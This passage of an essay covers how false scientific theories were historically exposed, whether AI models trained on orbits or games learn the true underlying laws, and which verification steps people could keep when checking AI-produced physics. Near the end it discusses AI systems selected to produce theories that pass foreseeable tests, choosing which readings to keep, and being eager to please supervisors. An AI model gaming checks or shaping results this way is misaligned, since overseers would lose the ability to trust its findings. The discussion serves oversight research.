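The route doesn't predict speed well, since extrapolation took 4 years in one case and 214 in another. Scientists mostly had to wait for the means to make a check, then moved quickly once they had them. Galileo saw the phases of Venus about two years after the first telescopes appeared, and Kaufmann's first results came about three years after Marie and Pierre Curie discovered radium. The exception is Mercury, whose surplus motion Le Verrier reported in 1859. Astronomers had both the measurement and the calculation for 56 years before they had a better theory.

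Much of the equipment, like Rubens's infrared instruments, was built for some other purpose, which makes the cost of a test hard to plan. Perry's objection to Kelvin needed only pen and paper, but few people took notice of it.

A typical waiting time before exposure, calculated from this table, would be too short because the table leaves out every false theory that is still passing its tests. Those theories have no exposure date to record.

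### The longest wait

If the Earth circles the Sun, a nearby star should appear to move back and forth each year against more distant ones, an effect called stellar parallax. Aristotle argued in the fourth century BC that a moving Earth would make the stars appear to shift, and nobody saw this. When Aristarchus of Samos proposed a century later that the Earth goes round the Sun, he had to suppose that the stars were enormously far away.

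He was right. A star's parallax in arcseconds is 206,265 divided by its distance in Earth-Sun distances. The star 61 Cygni, one of the nearest, is about 720,000 Earth-Sun distances away, so its parallax is 0.29 arcseconds, about 400 times too small for Brahe's observations to show.

Brahe also argued against such distances because he thought they would make the stars absurdly large. He believed bright stars were an arcminute or two wide. A star that looks as wide as its yearly shift must be as wide as the Earth's orbit, so bright stars with no visible shift would have to be even wider. His widths were wrong because the eye spreads a point of light into a small disc, and early telescopes did the same.

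In 1674 the English scientist Robert Hooke announced a parallax of nearly 30 arcseconds for the star Gamma Draconis, more than a thousand times the true value. Bradley observed the same star to check this. It shifted by 20 arcseconds each way, but three months out of step with the shift parallax would cause. Bradley had discovered aberration, a shift that depends on the direction of the Earth's motion rather than its position.

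Friedrich Bessel measured a parallax in 1838 by comparing 61 Cygni with two faint stars close to it in the sky. Aberration and the bending of light in the atmosphere hardly affected the comparison because they shifted all three stars almost equally. His result, 0.31 arcseconds, was about a tenth too high. By then, Newton's theory and Bradley's discovery of aberration had long since convinced astronomers that the Earth moves. For most of the 2,100 years, the missing parallax had counted as evidence for the false theory that the Earth stands still.

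### Combinations and false alarms

The routes rarely worked alone. Precise measurement in a new regime exposed the error in Wien's law, and a new dating method settled the dispute between physicists and geologists over the Earth's age. Bessel needed both a better instrument and a method that removed known errors. Often one route showed that a theory was wrong and another identified the error. Experiments on fast electrons showed that Newton was wrong to treat mass as constant, but choosing a replacement theory took decades of more precise work.

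False alarms lasted longer when they were harder to test in a different way. N-rays lasted about a year, because Wood could remove the prism. Kaufmann's result lasted three years, until Bucherer contradicted it using a different arrangement of fields. The residual in Venus's orbit lasted more than fifty years, because astronomers could only keep observing and recalculating. Strict statistical standards offer limited protection. The muon discrepancy had reached about five standard deviations when a new calculation removed it.

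### Do past failures count against present theories?

Scientific realists take a theory's success as good evidence that it is at least approximately true. Otherwise, as the philosopher Hilary Putnam put it, the success of science would be a miracle. In reply, Laudan's *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981) lists twelve theories that were successful but false, including the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, the humoral theory of medicine and two versions of the ether. Laudan counted a theory as successful if it had worked well, for instance by explaining many things and making confirmed predictions. The ether is his strongest case, because Fresnel's theory predicted the bright spot.

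Laudan guessed, without counting, that for every successful theory whose central objects really exist, one could find half a dozen whose objects do not. He also pointed out that a theory can be about real things and still be badly wrong. For example, successful geological theories before the 1960s assumed that continents never move sideways.

One clear case of a successful but false theory is enough to show that success does not guarantee truth. Peter Lewis argued in 2001 that whether success is a poor guide to truth is a separate question. Suppose that one of 121 theories is true and successful, and that 5% of the 120 false ones also succeed. Successful false theories then outnumber successful true ones six to one, which is Laudan's ratio, even though 95% of the false theories failed the test. The ratio is high only because true theories are rare.

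This defends success as a test, but each of the seven successful theories still has only a one in seven chance of being true. If half of all candidate theories were true, about 95% of those that passed the same test would be true. Lewis's point therefore supports confidence in present theories only if scientists now come up with true ones much more often than they used to.

In *The History of Science as a Graveyard of Theories*, the philosopher Moti Mizrahi objects that Laudan picked his examples to support his argument. Mizrahi searched the Oxford dictionaries of chemistry and physics and a companion to the history of science, and drew 40 of the 1,046 entries at random. He judged that scientists still accept 32 of the things described, such as electrons and enzymes, and have abandoned three: the ether, absolute space and epigenesis. The other five, including superstrings, are in dispute.

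Mizrahi is right about Laudan's list, but his own sample is biased the other way because it comes from dictionaries of present-day science, which mainly list what scientists now believe. A chemistry dictionary from 1750 would have made phlogiston look secure. Many of his entries, such as "ion" and "molecule", are also not separate theories that could each have failed. Mizrahi adds that phlogiston and caloric each lasted less than a century, while oxygen and molecules have lasted more than two. But Newton's gravitational force lasted 228 years, so surviving two centuries is not a reliable sign that a theory is true either.

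### Theories nobody has thought of

Some realists accept the list but argue that the parts of an old theory that produced its successes usually survive. Newton's theory attributed 531 arcseconds per century of the turning of Mercury's orbit to the pull of the other planets. Einstein kept that explanation and accounted for the remaining 43.

The philosopher Kyle Stanford (2003), in *Pyrrhic Victories for Scientific Realism*, replies that people can tell which parts of a theory will last only in hindsight. Stathis Psillos had argued that the ether's role in optics did not require it to be a mechanical substance, so the word referred to the electromagnetic field. But nineteenth-century physicists had considered whether the ether could play that role without being a mechanical medium, and said it could not. If they were wrong about which of their beliefs were essential, scientists today may be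 wrong about theirs.

Scientists often accept a theory by ruling out the competitors they can think of. In a 2006 book, Kyle Stanford argues that they have repeatedly failed to conceive of a competitor that fitted the evidence just as well and that later generations accepted. Kelvin's reasoning about the Sun's energy followed this pattern because it left out nuclear fusion.

The argument is a good reason not to treat the best known theory as the only possible one, but it gives no estimate of how many theories are missing or how different they would be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a new theory that keeps most of the old one isn't different enough to support the argument. Scientists also don't always miss the right answer. In the dispute over fast electrons, the correct formula was among the candidates from 1904. Bell tests can also rule out theories that nobody has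 conceived.

### Have present theories passed better tests?

The philosopher Ludwig Fahrbach argues in *Scientific Revolutions and the Explosion of Scientific Evidence* that the old failures hardly matter now, because present theories have passed far more tests, and those tests were more varied and precise. He estimates that the amount of research done each year has doubled every 15 to 20 years. If it doubles every 20 years, the share of all research that is more than t years old is 2^(−t/20). For t = 68 this is about 9%, so roughly nine-tenths of all research has taken place since the Second World War.

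Much of that work has tested accepted theories by accident. By 2013 chemists had registered 75 million substances, and each was a mild test of the periodic table, which limits how elements can combine. In 2005 two teams deliberately tested Einstein's equation E = mc² and confirmed it to within 0.00004%, 55 times as accurately as the best earlier test. Fahrbach looked for theories that had this kind of support in recent decades and then failed, and found no convincing example.

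Brad Wray objects that a realist in 1950 or 1890 could have said the same about the theories of the time. Fahrbach answers that their evidence was much weaker than ours. This is true of most theories but not of Newton's gravity, which Smith considers the best tested theory of its day. Fahrbach also writes that every theory on Laudan's list had been refuted before 1900, but the ether still had many supporters then. Florian Müller doubts that more research brings a proportional gain in success, since progress gets harder as a science matures.

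Where scientists test a theory also matters more than how many times they test it. Two centuries of planetary observations tested Newton's theory almost entirely at low speeds and in weak gravity. Fahrbach emphasizes variety for a similar reason, and his argument is most convincing when the kinds of evidence are very different. Fossils, DNA, anatomy and the distribution of species all support evolution, and it is hard to think of an error that would affect all four. Several of his other examples, such as the claim that there was an ice age 20,000 years ago, don't have to hold exactly or under all conditions.

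He leaves out fundamental physics, partly because some of its theories seem impossible to tell apart by observation and partly because, he says, quantum theory and special relativity contradict each other. Physicists usually say the conflict is between quantum theory and general relativity. Most of the theories in the table at the start of this section belonged to the fundamental physics of their day, so his argument gives no assurance about the theories that have since replaced them.

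## Can an AI system predict accurately and still have the wrong theory?

Engineers train many AI models only to predict what comes next in a record, so these models have no stated theory to compare with the facts. Researchers have to infer a model's theory, if it has one, from how it handles situations the record did not cover. The clearest experiments used planetary orbits, where researchers already knew the right theory.

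Even with perfect data, accurate prediction can fail to identify the correct law. Yuan and Liu (2026), in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, compare two forces that pull a body towards a centre. One weakens with the square of the distance, like Newton's gravity, and the other grows in proportion to the distance, like a spring's pull. Suppose both produce an acceleration of 1 at distance 1. A body that starts there, moving sideways at speed 1, follows the same circle at the same times under either force, so no recording of that circle can show which force is acting.

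Releasing the body from rest at distance 2 does separate the forces, because its acceleration is 1/4 under one and 2 under the other. After 0.4 units of time, the two predicted distances differ by about 0.14. If each measurement has an error of 0.1, five releases separate the forces by three standard deviations. Yuan and Liu prove, under some technical conditions, that a learner can recover the law if and only if the available experiments can tell every pair of candidate laws apart, so a better AI model cannot make up for a missing experiment.

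### A model that predicted orbits but not forces

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. Each had up to ten planets moving round a star under Newton's gravity, and the network learned to predict the next positions from the earlier ones. In solar systems it had never met, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. (R² is the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for, so 1 is perfect.)

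The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so the orbits were ellipses. A network could therefore predict them by Kepler's laws, without representing any force. To test whether the network did represent force, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it (trained it a little more on a new task) to give the force on a planet at each point of its orbit. Given 1% of the true forces in our Solar System as examples, it predicted the rest badly.

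They then repeated the test on 10,000 simulated systems. A planet's mass hardly affects its orbit, so positions alone do not reveal the force on it. The team gave the network two true forces from each test orbit, so it only had to account for the changing distance. They then ran symbolic regression on five random samples of the network's answers. In symbolic regression, a program searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. In the table, m₁ is the planet's mass, m₂ the star's mass and r the distance between them.

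| Sample | Formula for the force (up to a constant factor) |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂/r² |
| 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the five formulas do not contain the distance. The formula for sample 2 gives practically the same value, 0.54, for every planet, because none had more than a thousandth of the Sun's mass. As a control, the team used a simple program that was given the true masses, positions and velocities and estimated each force from the two most similar known cases. Symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from the program's estimates in all five samples, so the method was able to find the law.

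The table is better evidence that the network's answers followed no simple law than that the network had five laws. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample, but all the samples came from the same test, and a program that has to fit a formula to erratic numbers will find a different formula each time.

### The inductive bias probe

A network might fail to predict forces for a reason specific to that task, so Vafa and colleagues designed a more general test, the inductive bias probe. A model's inductive bias is its tendency to extend a few examples in one way rather than another. A network that has learned a theory should extend new examples in ways the theory allows.

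Their simplest case is a walker on a line of five positions, who starts at position 1 and at each step moves left, moves right or stays put. The theory is that only the walker's current position matters. "Right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end at position 2, so a network that has learned the theory should treat the two sequences alike.

To test this, the researchers randomly assign each position a label of 0 or 1 and attach the labels to 100 sequences of moves. They fine-tune a copy of the network on these examples and have it label other sequences. They do this 100 times, with new random labels and a fresh copy each time. Then they compare pairs of sequences. Two that end in the same position should always get the same label, and two that end in different positions should often get different ones. This gives two scores, where 1 means perfect behaviour and 0 means uninformative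 behaviour.

In the theory of orbits, only the masses, relative positions and relative velocities matter. The researchers calculated numerical labels from these quantities and compared the network with a program that received the quantities directly. The network often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

They also tested networks that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The theory there is that only the present board matters. The table gives the scores for a transformer and for an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sequence one step at a time. The "untrained" networks learned only from the fine-tuning examples.

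| Network | Walker, same position | Walker, different positions | Othello, same board | Othello, different boards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, untrained | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, trained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

The trained transformer's top-ranked move was legal 99.9% of the time in Othello and always legal for the walker, yet its scores are mediocre. In Othello, training did not raise its score for identical boards and lowered its score for different ones, probably because different boards can allow the same next moves. The transformer scored 0.46 on pairs of different boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 on pairs with different legal moves. It had apparently learned enough about the board to work out the legal moves, and errors about the rest of the board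 did not affect those predictions, much as Bradley's wrong rule for adding velocities made no noticeable difference at the Earth's speed.

A network with a mediocre score may still have learned something useful. When the team fine-tuned the same transformer to identify which player had more pieces on the board, it was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for the untrained one.

### Changing what the network sees

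Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure with forces to how the network received positions and how much of the past it saw. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about 0.014 Earth–Sun distances wide, and given every bin its own code. The codes started out random, so the network had to learn from the data which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had learned this only roughly. The best linear formula for recovering a position from its code had an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud. A network that represents distances this poorly can hardly compute a force that depends on 1/r².

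They then trained transformers on a simpler problem, one planet orbiting a star of fixed mass, and entered the positions as ordinary numbers instead of bins. Small errors now accumulated from step to step until the predicted planet fell into the star or flew off. Adding random noise to the positions during training largely fixed this, because the transformers had to learn to correct errors. With the best settings, they predicted more accurately than transformers that used bins.

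The networks still did not work like Newton's theory. Liu and colleagues looked for linear formulas that recover physical quantities from a network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. When the network saw 100 past positions, the formulas recovered the size and shape of the ellipse with an R² of 0.998, but the force with an R² of only about 0.9. When it saw just two, the R² was about 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse.

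Two positions are enough because of the form of Newton's law. If the planet's position was **p** a short time Δt ago and is now **q**, at distance r from the star, then

next position ≈ 2**q** − **p** − GM**q**Δt²/r³,

where G is the gravitational constant and M the star's mass. With GM = 1 and Δt = 0.2, as in the study, a planet on a circle of radius 1 moves from (0.9801, −0.1987) to (1, 0). The formula puts it next at (0.9799, 0.1987), and the true position is (0.9801, 0.1987). A network that sees only two positions has little choice but to compute something like the last term, which is the force.

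This worked only because every star had the same mass. In Vafa's simulations the stars ranged from half to five times the Sun's mass, and working out how strongly a particular star pulls takes at least three positions. Liu and colleagues also limited the network to two positions because they knew that Newton's law needs no more, which built part of the answer into the design. They describe the restriction as a general assumption that nature works locally, but without knowing the law they would have had no reason to choose two positions rather than five.

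The Newton-like network also predicted less accurately than the Kepler-like one, which could use many past positions to reduce the effect of noise. Anyone who chose between them by how accurately they predicted orbits would have picked the network that represented the force less well.

### Did fine-tuning destroy the evidence?

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, object that fine-tuning alters the network it is supposed to test. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the trained network unchanged and fitted only a linear formula to its activations. On 50 sets of unfamiliar orbits, the forces given by this formula had a correlation of 0.91 with the true forces, compared with 0.05 after full fine-tuning. Fine-tuning had removed much of the network's information about speed and distance, perhaps because all the stars in the fine-tuning data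 had the same mass, so fitting the data hardly required a more general description.

Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. Internò and colleagues tested other networks on a simulated supernova, which they predicted poorly. The formula fitted to the activations before fine-tuning gave energies that were wrong by about 140% on average. After fine-tuning, the error was 18%, because the network had learned the answer from the fine-tuning examples.

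These results weaken the claim that the orbit network had learned nothing about forces, but they do not show that it had learned Newton's law, since the forces recovered from its activations were still wrong by about 25% on average. Even if a researcher can extract information from the network, the network may not use it on a new task, and Vafa's probe measures whether it does.

All three orbit studies used fairly small networks, and their tests depended on knowing the right answer. Vafa and colleagues needed the true forces and a list of the quantities that matter, and the other two studies required knowing which quantities to look for in the activations. But even without Newton's law, someone who had measured some forces and the relevant masses and distances could have seen one warning sign, which was that the formulas changed from sample to sample.

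### Language models in invented worlds

Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at ten of them, without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the models' estimates for the other positions were poor. All three models date from 2025, and in later tests, newer models have to do more than fill in numbers.

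*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven language models on 22 simulated worlds with unfamiliar laws, such as forces that change with time or come from hidden particles. Each model chose where to place particles, received data on how they moved, and then submitted a written explanation and a program that predicted the motion. To pass, it needed a prediction error below 10% of the natural variation and an explanation that scored at least 0.9 out of 1.

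| Model | Typical prediction error | Average explanation score | Worlds passed in one attempt | Worlds passed in five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.002 | 0.59 | 22% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.01 | 0.61 | 26% | 50% |

GPT-5.5 predicted about five times as accurately as Claude Opus 4.7 but passed fewer worlds. Their explanation scores are too close to separate them, so the effect of giving them more rounds of experiments is better evidence. GPT-5.5's predictions kept improving after four rounds, but its explanations did not. Wiemann and colleagues think it settled on a law early and then adjusted the constants, as a defender of Wien's law could have done with measurements of visible light. Another Claude model marked the explanations and might have favoured Claude Opus 4.7, but it gave GPT-5.5 the higher marks when both models had only two, four or eight rounds.

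The models in that test were asked to find a law. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) placed twelve models in simulated rooms without telling them anything was unusual. One room obeyed ordinary physics, and each of the other fourteen had one altered law. The models could push and throw objects and build measuring devices. An AI judge counted a discovery only if the model stated the law correctly and the model's own experiments supported its whole report.

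GPT-6 Astra made a discovery in 16.7% of its runs in the altered rooms, and the other eleven models made none. Its experiments supported 97.6% of its reports, but only 19% stated the law correctly. In one room, for example, it showed that certain red balls attract each other but not how the attraction depends on distance. Claude Opus 5 identified the altered law in 16.7% of runs, but none of its reports passed the check on evidence. In the room with ordinary physics, the judge rejected 13 of the 36 reports because they claimed an anomaly that did not exist or gave an unsupported explanation.

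Astra sometimes designed an experiment for which two explanations predicted different results. For example, a red ball and a blue ball had changed colour when they collided and changed back when they collided again. Either the balls were exchanging colours or each collision was turning red to blue and blue to red. Astra made two red balls collide, and both stayed red, which ruled out the second explanation. When Yang and colleagues told Astra to look for altered laws and gave it a clue about each room, its discovery rate rose to 28.6%. Raising the limit from 100 turns to 500 did not help, because Astra stopped after about 40 either way, sometimes before answering questions it had raised itself.

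## Which steps of each check would people still control?

The researchers who tested the orbit networks could see that something was wrong because they already knew Newton's law. Nobody would have a known law to compare with a new theory from a superhuman AI, so people would have to test it as physicists tested Wien's law. Somebody has to derive a prediction, choose where to test it, build and calibrate an instrument, take the data and analyse them. If the data differ from the prediction, somebody also has to explain the difference and perhaps propose a rival theory.

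The table gives estimates of whether people could do each step without the AI that produced the theory. No study appears to have measured this, so the entries are inferences from the historical cases and from what AI systems could do in late 2026.

| Step | More precise measurement | New instruments | Extrapolation | Unification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derive the prediction | Rarely | Sometimes | Sometimes | Rarely |
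| Choose where to test | Yes | Yes | Yes, but with little guidance | Sometimes |
| Build and calibrate the instrument | Usually | Sometimes | Sometimes | Usually |
| Take the data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Analyse the data | Usually | Sometimes | Usually | Usually |
| Explain a residual | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Propose a rival theory | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely |

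### Predictions that people cannot derive

People can test a prediction without being able to derive it. Physicists could compare Planck's radiation formula with measurements in October 1900, two months before he justified it with quanta. If an AI supplied its theory as a formula or a program, people could calculate predictions for conditions the AI had never mentioned. If it supplied only numerical predictions, it would have to state them before the measurement so that it couldn't adjust the theory to fit the result.

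Biologists already test AI designs in this way. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that Claude models designed proteins to attach to 15 targets and succeeded with 14. Two outside firms made the proteins and found that between 22 and 35% of the designs worked, depending on the setup. Anthropic published these figures itself. The firms could test the proteins without knowing why a model had chosen a particular shape, so their result shows that some of the proteins bind, but not that the model's reasoning was right.

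Precision tests depend more on the AI, because they need a calculation as accurate as the measurement. The muon discrepancy disappeared when theorists raised their value for one term by 3%. If only the AI could do such a calculation, people could see whether the result matched the measurement but could not judge whether a later correction to the calculation was justified.

AI systems could already do much of this work by autumn 2026. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems, most of which would take a leading specialist about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them with web access and 46 without, for an average of under $3 each. The team ran each system only once, so the three-problem difference could be due to chance.

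The team at first marked several of Astra's answers wrong, but then found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. Once the experts corrected these, all of Astra's disputed answers turned out to be right. According to unwire.hk's *GPT-6 Astra 做未公開物理題 50 題答對 49 題兼挑出人手答案錯處* (2026), the score before the corrections was close to 90%, and Astra itself pointed out the mistakes when the researchers gave it the experts' solutions. The physicist Andreas Karch said that one of the faulty solutions was his.

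The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026) describes a similar result. Researchers at Yale University and elsewhere reviewed 250 answers that AI models had supposedly got wrong on physics tests, and only 12 contained real physics errors. In both cases people had relied on an answer key that was less reliable than what they were testing.

But the experts in *TheoPhysEval* recognised their mistakes once they looked again, so people can check some work they would have got wrong themselves. Checking can also be quicker than discovering. Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model spent 12 hours proving a formula about gluons, the particles that carry the strong force. Four physicists who had failed to find the answer themselves then took a week to break down the proof, check it by hand and write it up.

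Checking can also take longer than drafting. Sky News Arabia reports that ChatGPT and Claude together drafted a paper on high-energy physics in a few hours, and that people needed weeks to check it. OpenAI gave an AI-produced proof about quantum field theories to outside experts, who had published nothing about it when Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* appeared.

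All these results concern well-defined problems in fields that have human specialists. The Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz said that some deep physics may be as far beyond people as chess is beyond cats, according to Physics World. If he is right, people could test a theory of that physics only by checking its predictions.

### Choosing conditions the AI did not suggest

People can choose test conditions without understanding the theory. Suppose the theory fails in a fraction q of the regimes that a laboratory can reach, and experimenters pick regimes at random. The chance that n tests all miss the failure is

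(1 − q)ⁿ.

If each independent test has a 10% chance of exposing a failure, people need 29 tests for a 95% chance of finding at least one. If each test has a 1% chance, they need 299. No number of tests will help if the theory fails only in regimes that nobody can reach.

Experimenters can improve their chances of exposing a false theory by testing it under extreme conditions, since many false theories fail as some ratio grows. Without a rival theory, however, they can't calculate which quantity to change or how far. They may also misjudge which conditions are extreme. Room temperature, for example, turned out to be cold for diamond.

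In late 2026 people still seemed better than AI at deciding what is worth investigating. Chandra and colleagues write that the agents they know tend to concentrate on details that people find uninteresting, and are poor at switching from a problem that proves too hard to a related one. They say this is an impression they cannot quantify.

*FrontierPhysics* (2026) tested AI agents on a wider task. The agents had to plan and carry out 56 research projects, which 42 physicists had based on their own work, and write a paper on each. None of the 26 configurations succeeded in more than 46 of 168 attempts (27%). People who reviewed the attempts found that the best agents mainly lacked rigour and expert intuition, not knowledge of physics. Agents may improve quickly, and even a system that is poor at choosing research questions could produce a theory that people cannot follow.

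### Instruments that AI designs and runs

People could still use balances, thermometers, spectrometers and telescopes. These were understood and calibrated before the AI existed, so it cannot have caused their faults. It cannot have caused faults in old measurements either, but it may have learned those measurements in training. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each solved 46 of the 50 physics problems without web access, and Chandra and colleagues infer that the leading models have memorised much of the literature. A theory from such a system should therefore fit the published data, so that fit is only weak evidence for the theory.

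Data that nobody has fully analysed would make a better test. In Quanta Magazine's *In an Age of AI, a Physicist Seeks What Endures* (2026), the Yale physicist Sarah Demers describes returning to past experiments with questions that once did not justify reviving old computers and code. This is now practical because AI can read the old material. She adds that researchers have to check carefully whether such data are safe to use. Here the AI does part of the analysis but had no part in the measurements.

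New instruments are a harder case. *Designing physics experiments with artificial intelligence* (*Nature*, 2 September 2026) describes AI moving from adjusting a few settings to proposing entirely new layouts of equipment, by searching a vast number of possible arrangements for the best one. Quanta Magazine quotes a physicist who thinks such ideas would have made the gravitational-wave detector LIGO 10 to 15% more sensitive if they had been available when it was built.

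People have sometimes understood these designs afterwards. The physicist Mario Krenn gave a program called MELVIN a set of optical parts and expected it to find entangled states with at most nine dimensions, where more dimensions mean more complex entanglement. It found an arrangement that produced many more. According to Scientific American, Krenn eventually worked out that the program had used a technique several teams developed in the 1990s. More recently, he and his colleagues have used language models to produce designs that researchers can examine and apply to new problems, according to the University of Tübingen's *AI develops easily understandable solutions for unusual experiments in quantum physics*.

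People could also use familiar objects to calibrate an instrument they did not understand, as the Venetians did with Galileo's telescope. This would show whether the instrument's readings are correct, but not what it fails to detect. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) describes how physicists could optimise a whole collider detector at once, from its materials to the triggers that decide which collisions to record, to get the best chance of finding one chosen signal within a budget. A detector built for one hypothesis may be bad at showing that a different one is true.

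This could happen without any mistake, because the best experiment for someone who trusts a theory can be useless for finding out that the theory is false. In the earlier example of y = ax, an AI that believed the formula would take every reading at x = 10, the largest value available, because that gives the most precise value of a. Readings at only one value of x could not reveal that the true law is curved.

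AI systems are also beginning to run experiments. Logan Wright's team at Yale studies how laser pulses of different shapes affect a rubidium atom, and Claude controls the pulses and collects the data. The News International reports that this setup can do a week of human work in one night. Wright expects that AI will soon design an experiment that people cannot understand.

QuEra builds quantum computers that hold atoms in place with lasers, which sometimes drift off their exact frequency. A team had spent two to three weeks writing a recovery program that could handle only the failures it had anticipated. QuEra then gave the calibration problem to Claude, which experimented on a laser test bench, partly overnight and alone, and engineers turned its findings into an ordinary fixed program. *ИИ научился настраивать квантовый компьютер, и делает это гораздо быстрее человека* (2026), a Russian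 news report, says that this program restored the laser in 695 of 700 trials. Claude also corrected a defect that people had missed when they tuned the laser by hand.

In both laboratories, people could have done the work themselves, but more slowly. QuEra's engineers also knew what frequency the laser should have and checked its tuning with independent measurements. People would therefore give up this step for convenience, not because they had lost the ability to do it.

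### Residuals, other fields and rival theories

Smith lists thirteen possible sources of a gap between a planet's calculated and observed positions, six in the observations and seven in the calculation. People could still search for the six in the observations, for example by remeasuring with a different instrument. If the AI alone could do the calculation, it would have to find most of the other seven.

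People could still check an explanation they couldn't have found themselves if the proposed cause has a second observable effect. Neptune, for example, was proposed to explain irregularities in Uranus's orbit, and it could also be seen through a telescope. People couldn't check the explanation if the AI accounts for a gap between prediction and observation with a correction deep inside its own calculation.

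Unification depends on the AI at two points. The first is noticing that a theory has consequences for another field. Kelvin's theory gave an age for the Earth in years, so geologists who could not follow his mathematics still saw that it was too short. A superhuman AI's theory might have consequences for chemistry or geology that no chemist or geologist would recognise.

The other difficulty is that Kelvin's error showed up as a clash only because physicists and geologists had worked separately. If one AI wrote the theories for both fields, it would probably make them consistent before anyone saw them. It might do this by correcting a mistake or by building the same mistake into both, and people couldn't tell which from the agreement alone.

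Rival theories are the hardest thing for people to supply, and without one they may be unable to tell which part of a theory is wrong. They could make crude rivals by adding a small term to the AI's formula, as Law B does to Law A, and work out where the two formulas' predictions would differ. This requires a formula short enough to alter sensibly. The true theory may also differ from the AI's in a way that nobody thinks of.

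With web access, Astra failed only one problem in *TheoPhysEval*. The problem asked for an equation that would produce a given curve, and no other system solved it either. Working back from data to a law resembles inventing a theory, but this failure is weak evidence that AI is bad at it, because it is one problem and its solution involved some play on the question's wording.

### Theories chosen to pass the expected tests

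An AI can be wrong in two ways that call for different checks. It may make an honest error, as Newton did, in which case the places where its theory fails are unrelated to the tests people prefer to run. Or it may have arrived at a theory because that theory passes the tests people usually run. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because developers who reward a system whenever its theories pass certain tests are selecting for theories that pass them, including false ones.

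Suppose people run five tests. A true theory passes them all, and a false theory that wasn't selected to pass them has an even chance of failing each one. The false theory passes all five only once in 32 times, so passing is 32 times as probable for a true theory as for a false one. If the AI knew the tests and kept only theories that pass them, every false theory it kept would pass too. The likelihood ratio would then be 1, so passing would be no evidence that a theory is true. Passing two more tests that the AI couldn't foresee would give a ratio of 4.

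There is little direct evidence of how often AI systems shape physics results to fit what their supervisors expect. In *Vibe physics*, Schwartz (2026) describes supervising Claude Opus 4.5 through a real calculation, which took two weeks instead of the usual year and went through more than 110 drafts. He found it fast, tireless and "eager to please". This is one physicist's impression of a model that newer ones have since overtaken, and a model can be eager to please without shaping its results. But that eagerness would make a system prefer the answer its supervisor expects.

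An AI could foresee some of these checks more easily than others. A more precise repeat of a standard measurement is the easiest to foresee. A test with a new instrument is harder to foresee, unless the AI designed the instrument. A test that extrapolates to new conditions is the hardest, if people choose those conditions after the AI has committed to a theory.

The difference also affects which steps people should keep. If a theory is wrong because of an honest error, it matters little who takes the data, as long as the instrument doesn't rely on the theory. But an AI that takes or analyses the data for a theory chosen to pass the check could also choose which readings to keep. People can take the data themselves, but they are already starting to hand that step over to AI.

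### More theories than anyone can test

People need time for the steps they can do, and AI is producing ideas faster than laboratories can test them. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) discusses a survey of 637 researchers in the United States and Britain by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. The researchers reported saving about seven hours a week by using AI, but 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, and 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research. Nearly half of those who saved time spent more than a quarter of it checking the AI's output.

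These are researchers' own estimates, in a study by a company that sells AI. Mihai Codreanu, who co-led the study, told Gamble that it did not examine the quality of the untested hypotheses, so many in the backlog may not be worth testing. He suspects most are at least plausible. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) also calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question for science funders and policymakers.

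Robots only partly solve this. The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments* describes a laboratory at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden where an AI system plans experiments on yeast and robots do much of the physical work. The AI generated 1,933 hypotheses involving 16 amino acids, and the researchers chose which to test from those involving five of the amino acids.

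People could keep the choice of what to test, but a laboratory with a long queue of tests may hand it to an AI. Codreanu is optimistic about systems that score hypotheses for feasibility, novelty and expected value. However, about half of the researchers in his survey said that AI encouraged safer projects in their own work. A test of a theory everybody trusts would score badly on expected value, for the same reason that it ranks low on Lindley's measure of expected information.

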